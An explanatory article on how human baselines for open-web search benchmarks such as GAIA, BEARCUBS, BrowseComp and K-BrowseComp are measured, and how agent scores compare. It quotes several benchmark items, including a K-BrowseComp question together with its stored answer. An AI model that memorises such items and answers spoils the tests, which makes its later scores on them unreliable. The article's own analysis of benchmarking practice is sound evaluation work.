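# Human baselines for hard open-web information-seeking tasks

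## What a human baseline for web search measures

A search agent is an AI system that issues queries, opens web pages and decides its own next step until it gives an answer. OpenAI's Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research are two commercial examples. Researchers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Many of these benchmarks consist of open-web information-seeking tasks, in which the solver has to search and browse for an answer that is on some publicly accessible page. Researchers often report a human baseline as a reference point for the agents' scores. The baseline is how well people do on the same tasks under stated conditions.

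A typical question of this sort comes from *K-BrowseComp*, a benchmark of Korean web search (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The task is to find the title of a song that is the fourth track on an album released in 2025. The title has five characters, not counting spaces, and the word 괜찮아 ("it's okay") appears seven times in the lyrics. The answer is 편의점 그녀 ("Convenience store girl").

Search engines match words and topics, and none of these clues is a word or topic that leads to the song. Without a lucky guess, a solver has to go through Korean albums from 2025 one at a time, check the length of track four's title, and, if it fits, open the lyrics and count. Checking a proposed answer takes a few minutes, because one page gives the album's year and track order, another gives the lyrics, and the solver only has to count to seven.

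This imbalance is deliberate. The contributors to K-BrowseComp typically started from a fact they had already verified, picked attributes of it that many other things share, and wrote the question backwards from there, with at least four constraints or reasoning steps. The method follows BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) compare the tasks in *GAIA*, an earlier benchmark for general AI assistants, to proof of work, in which a computer must solve a laborious problem whose solution is easy to verify. The method also makes grading easy, because a short answer only has to be checked against the stored one.

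A checker can confirm in a few minutes, from the album page and the lyrics, that "Convenience store girl" fits the clues, but not that it is the only song that does. Lee and colleagues therefore inspected by hand every case in which a model gave a concrete answer different from the stored one. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark built from recent news and records, researchers had several language models propose rival answers, and human verifiers tested each one against all the constraints. If these checks miss a second valid answer, a participant who finds it scores zero even though the answer is correct.

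### Three meanings of "human performance"

Published human figures for these benchmarks range from zero to nearly 100%, partly because "human performance" refers to three different quantities.

GAIA's human score comes from annotators who checked the questions while the benchmark was being built. After a writer drafted a question and its answer, two new annotators answered it independently. If all three agreed, the question stayed. If they disagreed, the team repaired or removed it; 68% of the questions needed no changes. Mialon and colleagues estimate the annotators' success rate at 92% and report that as the human score. The annotators did have to search for the answers themselves, but their job was to expose ambiguous questions, and the final question set depends on what they answered. A score from this stage is good evidence that the questions are clear and that ordinary people can answer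 them, but weaker evidence of how well a newcomer would do on the finished set.

Checking can also be much easier than what GAIA's annotators did. One group of verifiers for LiveBrowseComp received the writer's whole chain of evidence, visited each cited page and confirmed that the answer satisfied every clue. Checking an answer this way is quicker than finding it, and a high success rate would be almost no evidence of how hard the answer is to find.

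A second quantity is the score of fresh participants, who see only the question and work under a time limit. Lee and colleagues divided sixty questions among four native Korean speakers. Each question went to one person, who had one attempt and thirty minutes. The participants correctly answered one of the thirty questions that people had written, or about 3%. Such a figure estimates the chance that a person of this kind finds the answer under these conditions. Lee and colleagues note that their result does not measure what people could do with unrestricted time, collaboration or specialised tools.

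Researchers can also use fresh participants to compare two benchmarks. The solvers recruited for LiveBrowseComp solved 31% of its questions and 30% of those from BrowseComp. The researchers used this to argue that answers to the new questions were no harder to search for, so the much lower scores of AI models on them needed another explanation. Such a comparison depends less on how typical the solvers are than an absolute claim does, because unusual skill or boredom should affect both figures in roughly the same way.

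The remaining quantity is assumed rather than measured. *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025), a benchmark of 302 long research tasks, puts human performance at very close to 100% because people produced all the reference answers. Those people worked for one to two hours on each task, had their work reviewed by two separate teams and then corrected it. They could also reword the intermediate steps of a task when the search turned out differently from the plan, which no test-taker can do. The argument is also circular, because comparing a reference answer with itself can never show that it is wrong. One of VeriWeb's printed examples gives 1906 as the year the *Lusitania* sank, but the ship was launched that year and sank in 1915. The error does not affect the final answer to that task, but it went uncorrected through several rounds of review, and an assumed score of 100% makes no allowance for such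 errors.

The same team then recruited five new people and gave them twelve minutes per task on a sample of fifty tasks, but they completed none of the tasks in full. The same appendix therefore reports human performance on one benchmark as both nearly 100% and zero. Either figure alone will give readers a badly wrong idea of how people compare with agents.

Of the three quantities, the score of fresh participants is the natural one to compare with an agent's score, but people and agents should answer the same questions. Lee and colleagues ensured this by looking up the answers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already given to the sixty questions their participants received. GPT-5.5 scored 45.67% on all 300 of the benchmark's human-written questions, but 50% on the thirty given to people. With thirty questions, each is worth more than three percentage points, so a slightly easy or hard sample can shift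 a score noticeably.

Older benchmarks often measured human performance carelessly. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) re-examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests on which AI systems had come to outscore people. On almost all its tasks, the systems had answered the full test set, while people had answered only a sample of it, in one case 3%.

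### The choices that fix a baseline

Seven choices determine what a baseline of fresh participants measures: who takes part, which questions they get, how long they have, which tools they may use, what they earn, when they may give up, and how the researchers score the answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, covers many of the same choices. It calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the testing conditions, and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test. None of these items is specific to chemistry or biology.

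A human baseline depends on who takes part, because people who are better at searching, or who know the relevant websites and language, will find more answers. The baseline for *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) comes from six evaluators with a Master's or PhD and a background in language technology. The baseline for *MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark whose evidence includes video and images, comes from five undergraduates. In groups this small, one very good or very impatient searcher can change the average noticeably. Screening can also affect the result. Anyone who wanted to write questions for LiveBrowseComp first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions, and a baseline drawn only from people who pass such a test would be higher than one drawn from all applicants.

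The choice of questions can raise or lower a human score. MERRIN's students received fifty questions drawn at random, which keeps the sample representative of the benchmark. But a benchmark's questions may already have been filtered for difficulty. LiveBrowseComp gave each candidate question to three people and dropped it if any of them solved it within thirty minutes. This removed the easier questions, so a later group of human solvers will score lower than they would have on the unfiltered set.

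A short time limit makes people fail tasks they would have completed with more time. VeriWeb is the clearest example. The annotators who produced its answers had one to two hours, while the people in the timed test had twelve minutes. That difference is almost enough by itself to produce a large gap between the two groups' results.

Nearly all these studies let people use ordinary search engines but forbid AI assistants. This keeps the baseline human, but it probably also lowers the score below what the same people would achieve with their usual tools in 2026. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, which makes it harder to separate search from AI assistance. The VeriGUI Team explicitly barred the annotators who recorded the reference answers from using Google's summaries. It also barred them from using the browser's find-on-page shortcut during recording, which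 must have made long pages tedious to search. Agents would not face that restriction.

Pay can change how hard people try. Declerck and colleagues found hourly rates from $3.60 to $23.75 across SuperGLUE's tasks, and suggest that the lowest rate may be one reason people did so much worse than machines on that task, but nobody reran it at a higher wage to check. For long searches, the form of payment may matter as much as the amount, because a flat fee per question rewards stopping early and an hourly wage rewards continuing. VeriWeb paid its annotators a flat $50 per task for the reference answers and used reviewers to catch insufficient effort.

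Rules for giving up are easy to confuse with time limits, since a figure such as "two hours" can describe either. LiveBrowseComp's solvers had to spend at least two hours on a question before they could abandon it, whereas K-BrowseComp set a maximum of thirty minutes. EvoBrowseComp's evaluators kept going until they had a correct answer or two hours had passed, so every failed search lasted two hours. A minimum raises the score because some people who would have quit after twenty minutes keep working and find the answer in the second hour.

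A human baseline depends on how answers are scored. In VeriWeb's timed test, no participant finished a task, but on the easiest group of tasks they supplied 47% of the required items, so the human score there is either 0% or 47%, depending on whether partial answers earn credit. The baseline also depends on how people's results are combined. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from a majority vote among several workers, which tends to cancel individual mistakes. For at least one task, it was an average of individual scores. STREAM (ChemBio) asks researchers to justify the human summary figure if it is neither a mean nor the same measure they use for the model.

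EvoBrowseComp reports that two experts judged each answer and that the evaluator continued if it was wrong. Read literally, this means evaluators could submit an answer, learn that it was wrong and try again until the two hours ran out. K-BrowseComp's participants could submit only one final answer. People solving this kind of question often have a shortlist, so it helps them to learn that a promising candidate is wrong. An agent that gets one attempt and no feedback is therefore taking a harder test.

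### Attempts, elapsed time and total effort

Pass@k is the share of questions that a solver answers correctly in at least one of *k* attempts, so pass@1 is the share answered correctly in a single attempt. Lee and colleagues ran each model once per question and gave each question to one person, so their model and human scores are both pass@1. The main scores for LiveBrowseComp are averages over four attempts, which also estimate pass@1. Pass@4 computed from the same attempts would be equal or higher.

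The pass@k notation also works for people. LiveBrowseComp's filter removed every question that any of three people solved within half an hour, so those people have a thirty-minute pass@3 of zero on the remaining questions by construction. EvoBrowseComp's procedure of retrying after a wrong answer doesn't fit this notation well, because pass@k assumes independent attempts.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the *k*. A benchmark's grader can do this because it has the stored answer, but a user with four different song titles would have to check each one. This is feasible for questions like the one about the fourth track, where checking takes minutes. That is one reason repeated attempts help more on such tasks than on questions where a wrong answer looks as good as a right one.

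Time needs two measures. Elapsed time runs from when a question arrives to when the answer comes back, however many people or agents work on it. Total effort is the sum of everyone's working time. If four people search for the same song side by side and one finds it after 30 minutes, the elapsed time is 30 minutes and the total effort is two person-hours. In K-BrowseComp, 44 of the 60 human attempts ran the full 30 minutes without producing an answer. Lee and colleagues report these as 22 person-hours of unsuccessful search, which is total effort added up over many questions.

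The two measures are the same for a person working alone, as in most human baselines, but they can differ for agents because several copies can search at once. The VeriGUI Team set its twelve-minute limit to roughly the time that deep research agents and browser-using agents typically take per task. This makes elapsed time comparable between people and agents, but it doesn't show how much searching each did in that time.

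## GAIA and BEARCUBS, where most people succeed

In 2023 people answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins (add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation) answered 15%. Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA to produce such a gap. Other benchmark builders were looking for tasks that people find ever harder, such as law and science exams, but language models were already doing well on some of those. GAIA's questions are instead conceptually simple but tedious, because the solver has to complete a series of steps without a mistake.

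GAIA has 466 questions. Each has one short answer (a number, a few words or a comma-separated list), which a program marks by near-exact match. Some questions come with a file, such as a photo or a spreadsheet, and some are self-contained puzzles, so the benchmark tests more than web search.

A Level 1 question generally takes at most one tool and five steps, a Level 2 question takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and a Level 3 question can take any number of steps and tools. These limits are loose. One Level 1 question asks how many people a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The person answering it searched for the NIH, searched its site for the trial, checked the dates and read the number, 90, from a table, which took eight steps and eight minutes. One Level 3 question starts from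 a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The solver has to identify the one who appears smaller, work out which member of his astronaut group spent the least time in space (leaving out those who never flew), and give that member's surname and minutes in space.

Both questions say where to start, and each page leads to the next, so nobody has to go through a year of albums, as with the Korean song. GAIA's question writers often named the source to avoid ambiguity, which also makes a question much easier. One search is still rarely enough. When Mialon and colleagues typed the questions into a search engine and read the first page of results, they could answer 7.4% of the Level 1 questions and none at Levels 2 and 3.

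### How validation produced the 92%

GAIA's human score comes from the two annotators, here called verifiers, who independently answered each question a writer drafted. Each verifier recorded on a form their answer, whether it matched the writer's, and the cause of any mismatch. On the sample form that Mialon and colleagues print, the verifier wrote "my answer matches the correct answer", so verifiers apparently saw the writer's answer after giving their own and had some say in whether a mismatch was their own mistake.

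The team put 623 drafts through this process, which produced 1,246 answers. Both verifiers matched the writer's answer on 55% of the drafts, one did on 27%, and neither did on 18%. A draft counted as valid if both matched, or if one matched and the other had made a mistake. The team found 68% of the drafts valid and repaired or removed the rest. In a typical faulty draft, the writer asked about a web page without specifying which version, even though the answer differed between versions.

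The 92% is the share of verifiers' answers that were correct, counting only valid questions, and this restriction raises the score in two ways. The 18% of drafts that both verifiers missed are excluded, even if some were clear but hard. Of the 27% that one verifier missed, the team attributed about half to verifier error and about half to a faulty question, and the wrong answers to those faulty questions are excluded too. Every valid question has at least one correct answer out of two, so the score could not have fallen below 50% however poor the verifiers were.

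A hypothetical example illustrates how large the first effect could be. Suppose every draft question was sound and each of the two verifiers had an independent 70% chance of answering it correctly. Both would miss about 9% of the questions. Dropping those questions would raise the measured score from 70% to 77% without any change in the people or the questions themselves.

Over all 623 drafts, verifiers matched the writer in 68.5% of their attempts. This understates what people can do, because every faulty draft counts as a miss. But 92% is probably somewhat too high, since some of the discarded misses must have been ordinary human failures. A newcomer's true score is likely to be closer to 92% if most of the discarded drafts really were faulty, which seems plausible for first drafts of tricky questions. The published shares also imply a score of about 90% on the valid questions, and rounding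 doesn't quite explain the difference from 92%.

The finished benchmark also differs from the set of questions used to calculate the human score. About 424 of the 623 draft questions were valid, but GAIA has 466 questions, so at least 40 or so of them must be repaired drafts or have come from elsewhere. The human score does not appear to include new attempts at these.

Mialon and colleagues give the following results by level:

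| Level | Questions | Drafts valid as written | Human score | Average human time | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 75% | 93.9% | 6.8 min | 30.3% |
| 2 | 245 | 68% | 91.8% | 10.5 min | 9.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 47% | 87.3% | 17.7 min | 0% |

The human score falls only slightly as the questions get harder, but validation also removed the largest share of drafts at the hardest level. More than half of the Level 3 drafts failed, so the 87.3% human score at that level covers only the minority that passed.

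The average times may come from people who wrote the questions and already knew the route to the answer, because the writer's form has a field for the time taken and the verifier's form does not. A newcomer would probably need longer. Writers also had instructions to keep each question answerable in a reasonable time, so the times are short partly by design.

Mialon and colleagues write that a person working with GPT-4 and plugins seemed to offer the best ratio of score to time, but they did not test people answering questions with GPT-4's help. In their runs, a researcher chose the plugins for each question, because GPT-4 could not yet do so itself, and the model then produced the answer. On Level 1, this got 30% of questions right at about 39 seconds each, while people alone got 94% right at nearly seven minutes each. The model has the better ratio, but its 70% error rate makes it little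 use to someone who needs the right answer. People assisted by GPT-4 might well have beaten the overall human score of 92%.

### Whether the annotators were non-experts

Mialon and colleagues describe the annotators, who include both the writers and the verifiers, as non-experts. They were paid, US-based workers supplied by Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The paper reports that 61% had a bachelor's degree, 26% a master's and 17% a PhD, which adds up to 104%. It doesn't state the size of the group, but the percentages for age, sex and education all fit 23 people, with one person counted under two degrees.

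Everyone had a degree, while fewer than half of American adults have one, so it is fair to object that the 92% describes a well-educated minority. The objection matters less for the label "non-expert", which seems right for most of the questions in the sense of having no special knowledge of the subject. Reading an enrolment figure from a table takes no medical training, and a PhD in history would give a verifier no advantage on the acne question over a bachelor's degree.

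"Non-expert" describes the annotators' skill at this kind of task less well. They did annotation work for pay, they came from the same pool as the people who wrote the questions, and a university education gives practice in finding official sources and reading them carefully. GAIA's abstract goes further and compares the robustness of AI systems on such questions with that of "the average human", but a couple of dozen American graduates can't establish what the average human would score.

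### GAIA scores in 2026

AI systems have now reached the human figure on GAIA. An entry on the official leaderboard from CustomGPT.ai Research Lab, dated 3 June 2026, scored 93.36% on the test questions, whose answers are not public. In April, two entries tied for the highest score, 92.36%, in Steel.dev's *Leaderboard*, a vendor's list that tracks official entries. One of them, from Alibaba Cloud, combined models from six families, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

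The June score fits 281 correct answers out of 301, four or five more than a 92% score would give. The system scored 97.85% on Level 1, 91.82% on Level 2 and 87.76% on Level 3. The last two almost exactly match the human scores, so the system's whole lead comes from Level 1, the easiest questions. People got about 6% of those wrong, probably in large part through carelessness.

Such a score shows that software can now complete most of these multi-step tasks with no person choosing the tools during the run, which GPT-4 could not do in 2023. It is weaker evidence that an agent is better than a person, partly because each verifier worked alone and answered once, while the leading entries use several models and a team can see its score, change the system and submit again. JoinAI's four listed versions climbed from 86.71% to 90.7%. Much of that may be real improvement, but a team that keeps resubmitting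 will also benefit from lucky runs.

Pooling several attempts can raise a score. Steel.dev lists OpenAI's Deep Research at 67.36% for single attempts and 72.57% for the consensus of 64. People would gain from pooling too. At least one of the two verifiers was right on every valid question, so human pass@2 on those questions is 100% by construction. That number is no more meaningful than a pass@2 for agents chosen after the fact, but it shows that 92% is a poor measure of the most people could achieve together.

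Single models score lower in independent tests. *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard from Princeton University, scores agents on the 165 questions whose answers are public. Its best score was 64.85%, for a version of Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. GPT-5 scored 62.8%, although several of the systems that scored above 90% on the official test use it. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differ and all the models are from 2025 or earlier. Still, the software around a model clearly affects its score a great deal. Without the extra reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in one setup and 30.3% in another.

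Another problem is that GAIA's questions have been online since 2023, along with the answers to more than a third of them. The maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the questions with public answers because it was "no longer informative". A high score on the remaining questions is better evidence, but it doesn't show how reliable the agent is. *Benchmark*, another Princeton page on GAIA, separates accuracy from consistency over repeated runs, how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and robustness to changes in the wording or format of a task. Nobody measured the last three for GAIA's human verifiers.

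### BEARCUBS

*BEARCUBS* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar picture of human performance, but without GAIA's method of validation. It has 111 questions for agents that operate a live web browser. Text is enough to answer 56 of them, while the other 55 require the solver to watch a video, explore a map, play a browser game or do something similar. One asks for the colour of a circle that appears on the website Patatap when the background is pink and the user presses the "C" key.

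At least two authors checked each question and the recorded route to its answer. Because the questions had to be hard for machines, they discarded any that ChatGPT could answer, and any in the second group that Deep Research could solve by reading text alone. This lowers the scores of those systems and probably of similar ones. Nobody dropped a question because a test participant had failed it, so the human score doesn't have GAIA's upward bias. However, the answers are easy to search for, because nearly all the questions specify the source.

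People answered 94 of the 111 BEARCUBS questions correctly, or 84.7%. They answered 14 incorrectly and abandoned three. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points. Song and colleagues also report 83.6% on the text questions and 85.7% on the others, but one of their tables lists 46 correct out of 56 text questions and 48 out of 55 others, which would be 82.1% and 87.3%. The published percentages fit 55 text questions and 56 others, so one question may have moved between the groups. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overall score.

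Native speakers volunteered for the Arabic and Chinese questions, and the team hired three people through the freelance site Upwork for the Hindi, German and Finnish ones. The hired participants earned $2.50 per question and another $1 for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to check their work. Annotators and some of the authors took the English-only set, leaving out any questions they had written or checked. Researchers who build web-search benchmarks are probably better than most people at answering them, so the English-only score may overstate how well the general public would do.

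Participants could give up after fifteen minutes, but most finished much sooner. The reported average is 4 minutes 46 seconds, although the averages for the two groups of questions combine to 4 minutes 51 seconds. The quickest answer took 26 seconds and the longest attempt over 27 minutes, so fifteen minutes was not a limit. Participants hit an average of 1.5 dead ends per question, and rated 55 questions easy, 36 medium and 20 hard.

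Missed details and unfamiliarity with the topic were the most common causes of error. One question asked which bird in the Asia expansion of the board game Wingspan has "Great" in its name and can live only in wetlands. The participant didn't know the game, picked a website that lacked the expansion and habitat information, and then overlooked the part about Asia. Two other participants found the right source but couldn't get the answer from it. One opened the right page of a magazine and missed the answer. The other found the right website of snow leopard tracking data but gave up because they couldn't tell which map markers showed the animal at the required times.

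On the BearCubs leaderboard of July 2025, the best system, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, scored 65.8%. It got 43 text questions right, while people got 46. Most of the human lead came from the other questions, which involved tasks such as watching videos and playing games. The agent got 30 of these right and people got 48. The agent results are more than a year old, and newer systems have probably narrowed the gap.

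## BrowseComp's trainers and their two-hour limit

People answered only about a quarter of BrowseComp's questions correctly, compared with the great majority on GAIA and BEARCUBS. Most questions on those two benchmarks specify a website or document to start from, while BrowseComp's usually don't. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions cover entertainment, science, sport, history and other subjects, and each has a short reference answer for grading responses.

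The participants in the human study were trainers, the industry's word for paid contributors who write or attempt questions for an AI developer. Trainers also wrote the questions, but nobody in the study attempted their own.

### How trainers wrote and screened the questions

Trainers started with a known answer and wrote a question to fit it, a method that K-BrowseComp's contributors copied. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark, they added conditions until no other answer fitted. Ryan Lee's notes *BrowseComp* (2025) reproduce a sample question that OpenAI showed to trainers. It asks for the title of a research paper and gives only the conference, a six-year span, and the universities where the first and fourth authors earned their undergraduate degrees.

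The conference published thousands of papers in those years. As with the Korean song, checking a candidate is quick, but finding one requires looking up authors one after another or thinking of a shortcut, such as searching for language researchers who studied at one of the two universities.

A writer who knows the answer is a poor judge of how hard it is to find, so OpenAI had the questions checked against a search engine, AI models and other people.

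*LakeQA* describes the search-engine check as up to five simple queries, none of which could reveal the answer. Galileo (2026), a company that sells AI evaluation tools, describes it as exactly five Google searches with the answer absent from the first page of results. Ryan Lee refers to the first few pages of results, which may be the same rule, since five searches produce five first pages.

The models also had to fail each question. Ryan Lee lists GPT-4o with and without browsing, o1 (an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering), and an early version of Deep Research. *LakeQA* mentions OpenAI's Deep Research without saying that it was an early version. The distinction matters because the version OpenAI later tested answered half the questions. o1 also later answered almost 10% of the questions it had supposedly failed. A model that fails a question once may succeed on another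 attempt, so this check can't remove every question a model is able to solve.

Accounts differ on how people checked that questions were hard enough. *LakeQA* and Ryan Lee report that a question was too easy if another person could find the answer within ten minutes, and that the writer then had to revise it. *LakeQA* specifies that the writer did so by adding criteria. Galileo instead reports that questions went back for refinement if people solved them more than 40% of the time, and gives no time limit.

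These two rules are compatible if ten minutes was the standard for a single question and OpenAI allowed 40% of questions to fail it. One person either solves a question or doesn't, so a 40% rate requires either several solvers per question or several questions per writer. OpenAI probably used the second arrangement, which takes much less work, and had writers make their questions harder if other trainers kept solving them. If so, a question that someone solved in eight minutes could stay in the benchmark as long as most of that writer's questions were harder.

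*Benchmarking Browsing Agents*, a summary on a course website, overstates the evidence when it describes the questions as "verified to be unsolvable by humans in under 10 minutes", because at most one other person tried any given question for ten minutes and failed.

*BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark modeled on BrowseComp, used a stricter check for easy questions. Its writers also had to make sure that a search engine would not quickly give the answer away. Other annotators then tried the questions with a strict ten-minute limit, found 76 of them easy, and left 404 in the pool. Roughly one question in six was much easier than its writer had believed. If BrowseComp's writers misjudged as often and OpenAI applied the ten-minute rule loosely, a strict check might have caught a good part of the questions that trainers later solved.

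### What the trainers achieved

Trainers made 1,255 attempts. They reported a solution in 367 (29.2%) and gave up in the other 70.8%. Of the 367 answers, 317 (86.4%) matched the reference. Ryan Lee gives these counts, and Weights & Biases reports the same percentages in *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matched the reference | 317 | 25.3% |
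| Answer did not match | 50 | 4.0% |
| Gave up | 888 | 70.8% |

The term "solved" is misleading because it covers every attempt in which a trainer submitted an answer, right or wrong. Trainers submitted answers in 29.2% of attempts, and 86.4% of those answers matched the reference answer, so trainers were correct in about 25% of all attempts (0.292 × 0.864). This is the human figure to compare with an agent's accuracy, since an agent gets credit only when its answer matches the reference.

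With 1,255 attempts, the 95% margin of error on the 25% figure is about 2.5 percentage points. This assumes the attempts are independent, but each trainer probably made many of them, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The number of attempts is almost the same as the number of questions, which suggests that one trainer tried each question and that the study covered nearly the whole benchmark. People and agents therefore faced almost the same set, with no risk of an unusually easy sample like the one K-BrowseComp runs by using thirty questions. But one attempt per question is weak evidence of how hard any particular question is.

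The 25% may also slightly understate trainers' performance relative to agents'. Trainers who gave up submitted nothing, even if they had a plausible answer, while an agent that offers its best guess will sometimes be right by luck. Some of the 888 abandoned attempts would have produced matches if trainers had been required to guess.

Two later studies also found low human scores. *EvoBrowseComp* explicitly modelled its human test on BrowseComp's. Within two hours, its six evaluators solved 24% of the English questions they tried and 20% of the Chinese ones, or 22% overall. The questions were new, so the result doesn't show whether BrowseComp's own figure is accurate.

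*LiveBrowseComp* is a more direct test because its solvers scored 30% on BrowseComp's own questions. The researchers do not report what share of the solvers' answers matched the reference, so it's unclear whether to compare the 30% with 29% or with 25%. Either way, a different group of annotators got a similar result about a year later, so the low human score does not seem to come from an unusually weak or careless group of trainers.

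### The answers that did not match

Fifty of the trainers' answers differed from the reference answers. The obvious explanation is human error. After ninety minutes of searching, a solver might be tempted to accept a candidate that fits most of the clues. In the conference question, for example, that could be a paper whose fourth author earned a master's degree at the right university but was an undergraduate elsewhere.

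The reference answer may also be wrong, because the writer misread a page or relied on one that was wrong. Or the question may have a second valid answer that the writer didn't know about. Trainers combined several conditions to reduce this risk, but nobody can search the whole web for another paper that fits. OpenAI did find such faults. According to Weights & Biases, about 21 of the benchmark's original 1,287 questions were dropped because their reference answers were ambiguous or incorrect.

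The human score depends little on which explanation is right. People succeeded in 25% of attempts if all fifty answers were mistakes, and in 29% if all fifty were valid.

The cause of the fifty mismatches matters more for the highest score an agent can reach. If faulty questions caused all of them, about one in seven of the questions that trainers answered was faulty. If the rest of the benchmark were similar, an agent that always gave a correct answer might score only about 86%. The best agents now score above 90%, so at least some of the fifty were probably human mistakes. This isn't certain, because an agent can still be marked correct on a faulty question if it happens to choose the stored answer when two are valid, or repeats a wrong reference answer from a leaked copy of the benchmark.

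### Whether a give-up means a question is too hard for people

The trainers are experts in one respect. Weights & Biases calls them experienced, and people who write such questions learn how they are put together. They know, for instance, that "a learning institution" may be a deliberately vague name for a particular village school, and that the clues probably come from a few pages the writer had open.

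The trainers were experienced at this type of question, but they should not be called experts without qualification, because they were not experts on the subjects of the questions they attempted. Trainers wrote questions about topics they already knew, and other trainers then had to answer them. A question about an obscure cricket match, written by someone who has followed the sport for twenty years, may go to a person who has never seen a scorecard. The accounts of the study also don't describe the trainers as professional searchers, such as reference librarians or investigative journalists, who might well do better.

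The trainers may also have had little reason to keep going. BEARCUBS paid its hired participants a bonus for each correct answer, but neither Ryan Lee nor Weights & Biases mentions one for BrowseComp. Without a bonus, a trainer earns no more for finding the answer than for failing, and a flat fee would reward giving up early. Some people will persist out of pride or curiosity, but someone who has found no lead after an hour will probably not search as hard in the second hour as someone who needs the answer.

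A give-up therefore shows only that one person did not find the answer in about two hours under these conditions, not that the question is too hard for people in general. With one attempt per question, a 25% success rate is consistent with two very different possibilities. If every trainer had an independent 25% chance of answering any question, ten trainers working separately on each question would together find about 94% of the answers. If a quarter of the questions were easy for everyone and the rest were impossible, ten trainers would do no better than one. The truth is surely somewhere in between, but finding out where would take repeated attempts at each question by different people.

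Tests of Deep Research suggest that many of the abandoned questions are answerable. OpenAI ran the agent 64 times on each question. The agent never succeeded on 14% of the questions and always succeeded on 16%. When OpenAI gave it the correct answers to the questions it had never solved, the agent found supporting evidence on the web for most of them. Ryan Lee reasonably asks how OpenAI measured success in this test, since an agent that already has the answer may collect pages that happen to fit it. Still, few of the hardest questions are probably hard because the web lacks the information.

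Trainers submitted answers to 367 BrowseComp questions within two hours, and at least 317 of those answers were evidently right. Each of the other questions was tried by one trainer, who gave up. Some later papers nonetheless write as if trainers gave up on every question. K-BrowseComp (Lee et al.), for example, describes BrowseComp as questions that "even humans with access to a web browser can't solve within 2 hours". A reader who takes this literally will compare an agent's score of 90% with a human score of zero.

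### How agents' scores rose

OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 at first scored close to zero on BrowseComp, and web access helped GPT-4o very little. Without web access, o1 scored almost 10%, so a model that reasoned well and recalled what it had learned in training could do better than a weaker one with a browser.

Deep Research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp. OpenAI had trained it specifically for persistent browsing, including tasks like BrowseComp's, and Ryan Lee suggests treating its score as an upper bound rather than as a fair comparison for other models. That was reasonable in August 2025, but general-purpose models have since far exceeded that score. An agent had twice the human score on BrowseComp when the benchmark came out, whereas AI systems took more than two years to reach the human score on GAIA.

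The table below shows how scores have risen since then. The 2025 scores up to November come from *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* on Wizwand, a website that compiles published results. Most of the later scores come from Steel.dev's list for the same benchmark. The score for OpenAI's September 2026 model comes from its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which also gives the same single-agent scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

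| Date | System | Single model or agent | Several agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | – |
| By November 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9% | – |
| By November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
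| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – |

K-BrowseComp cites GPT-5.5's score of 84.4%, which is now well below the best results. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% is more than three and a half times the trainers' 25%. High scores also no longer require the largest models. In late September 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, which has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

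Progress at the top has slowed, at least for single models. The best score rose by about twelve percentage points between December 2025 and April 2026, but by less than one and a half points from April to September. On 1,266 questions, the margin of error for a score around 91% is about 1.6 points, so the order of the four highest single-model scores in the table is uncertain. Agents may be running out of questions they can get right, since some reference answers are probably still wrong or ambiguous.

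Nearly all these scores come from the companies that built the systems, and each chose its own set-up. OpenAI reports the highest score its system reached at any effort setting. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, with a limit of ten million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and automatic summaries of earlier work when the model's memory filled up. The trainers had two hours and, apparently, one attempt.

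Outside tests give some idea of how much the set-up matters. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, measured Claude Opus 5 at 89.0% (95% range 86.2% to 91.3%), close to Anthropic's own 90.8%. The width of the range suggests that OpenRouter tested a sample of about 600 questions rather than the full benchmark.

*LiveBrowseComp* reports much lower scores from a plainer set-up, in which eleven models had the same tools, at most 250 steps per question and no summarising of earlier work. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1%, against the 82.7% that OpenAI reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0%, against Google's 85.9%. Even the weakest of the eleven, DeepSeek v3.2, scored 51.4%, about twice the trainers' figure. The choice of set-up can therefore change an agent's score by ten or twenty points, but that is far too little to explain the gap between agents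 and the trainers.

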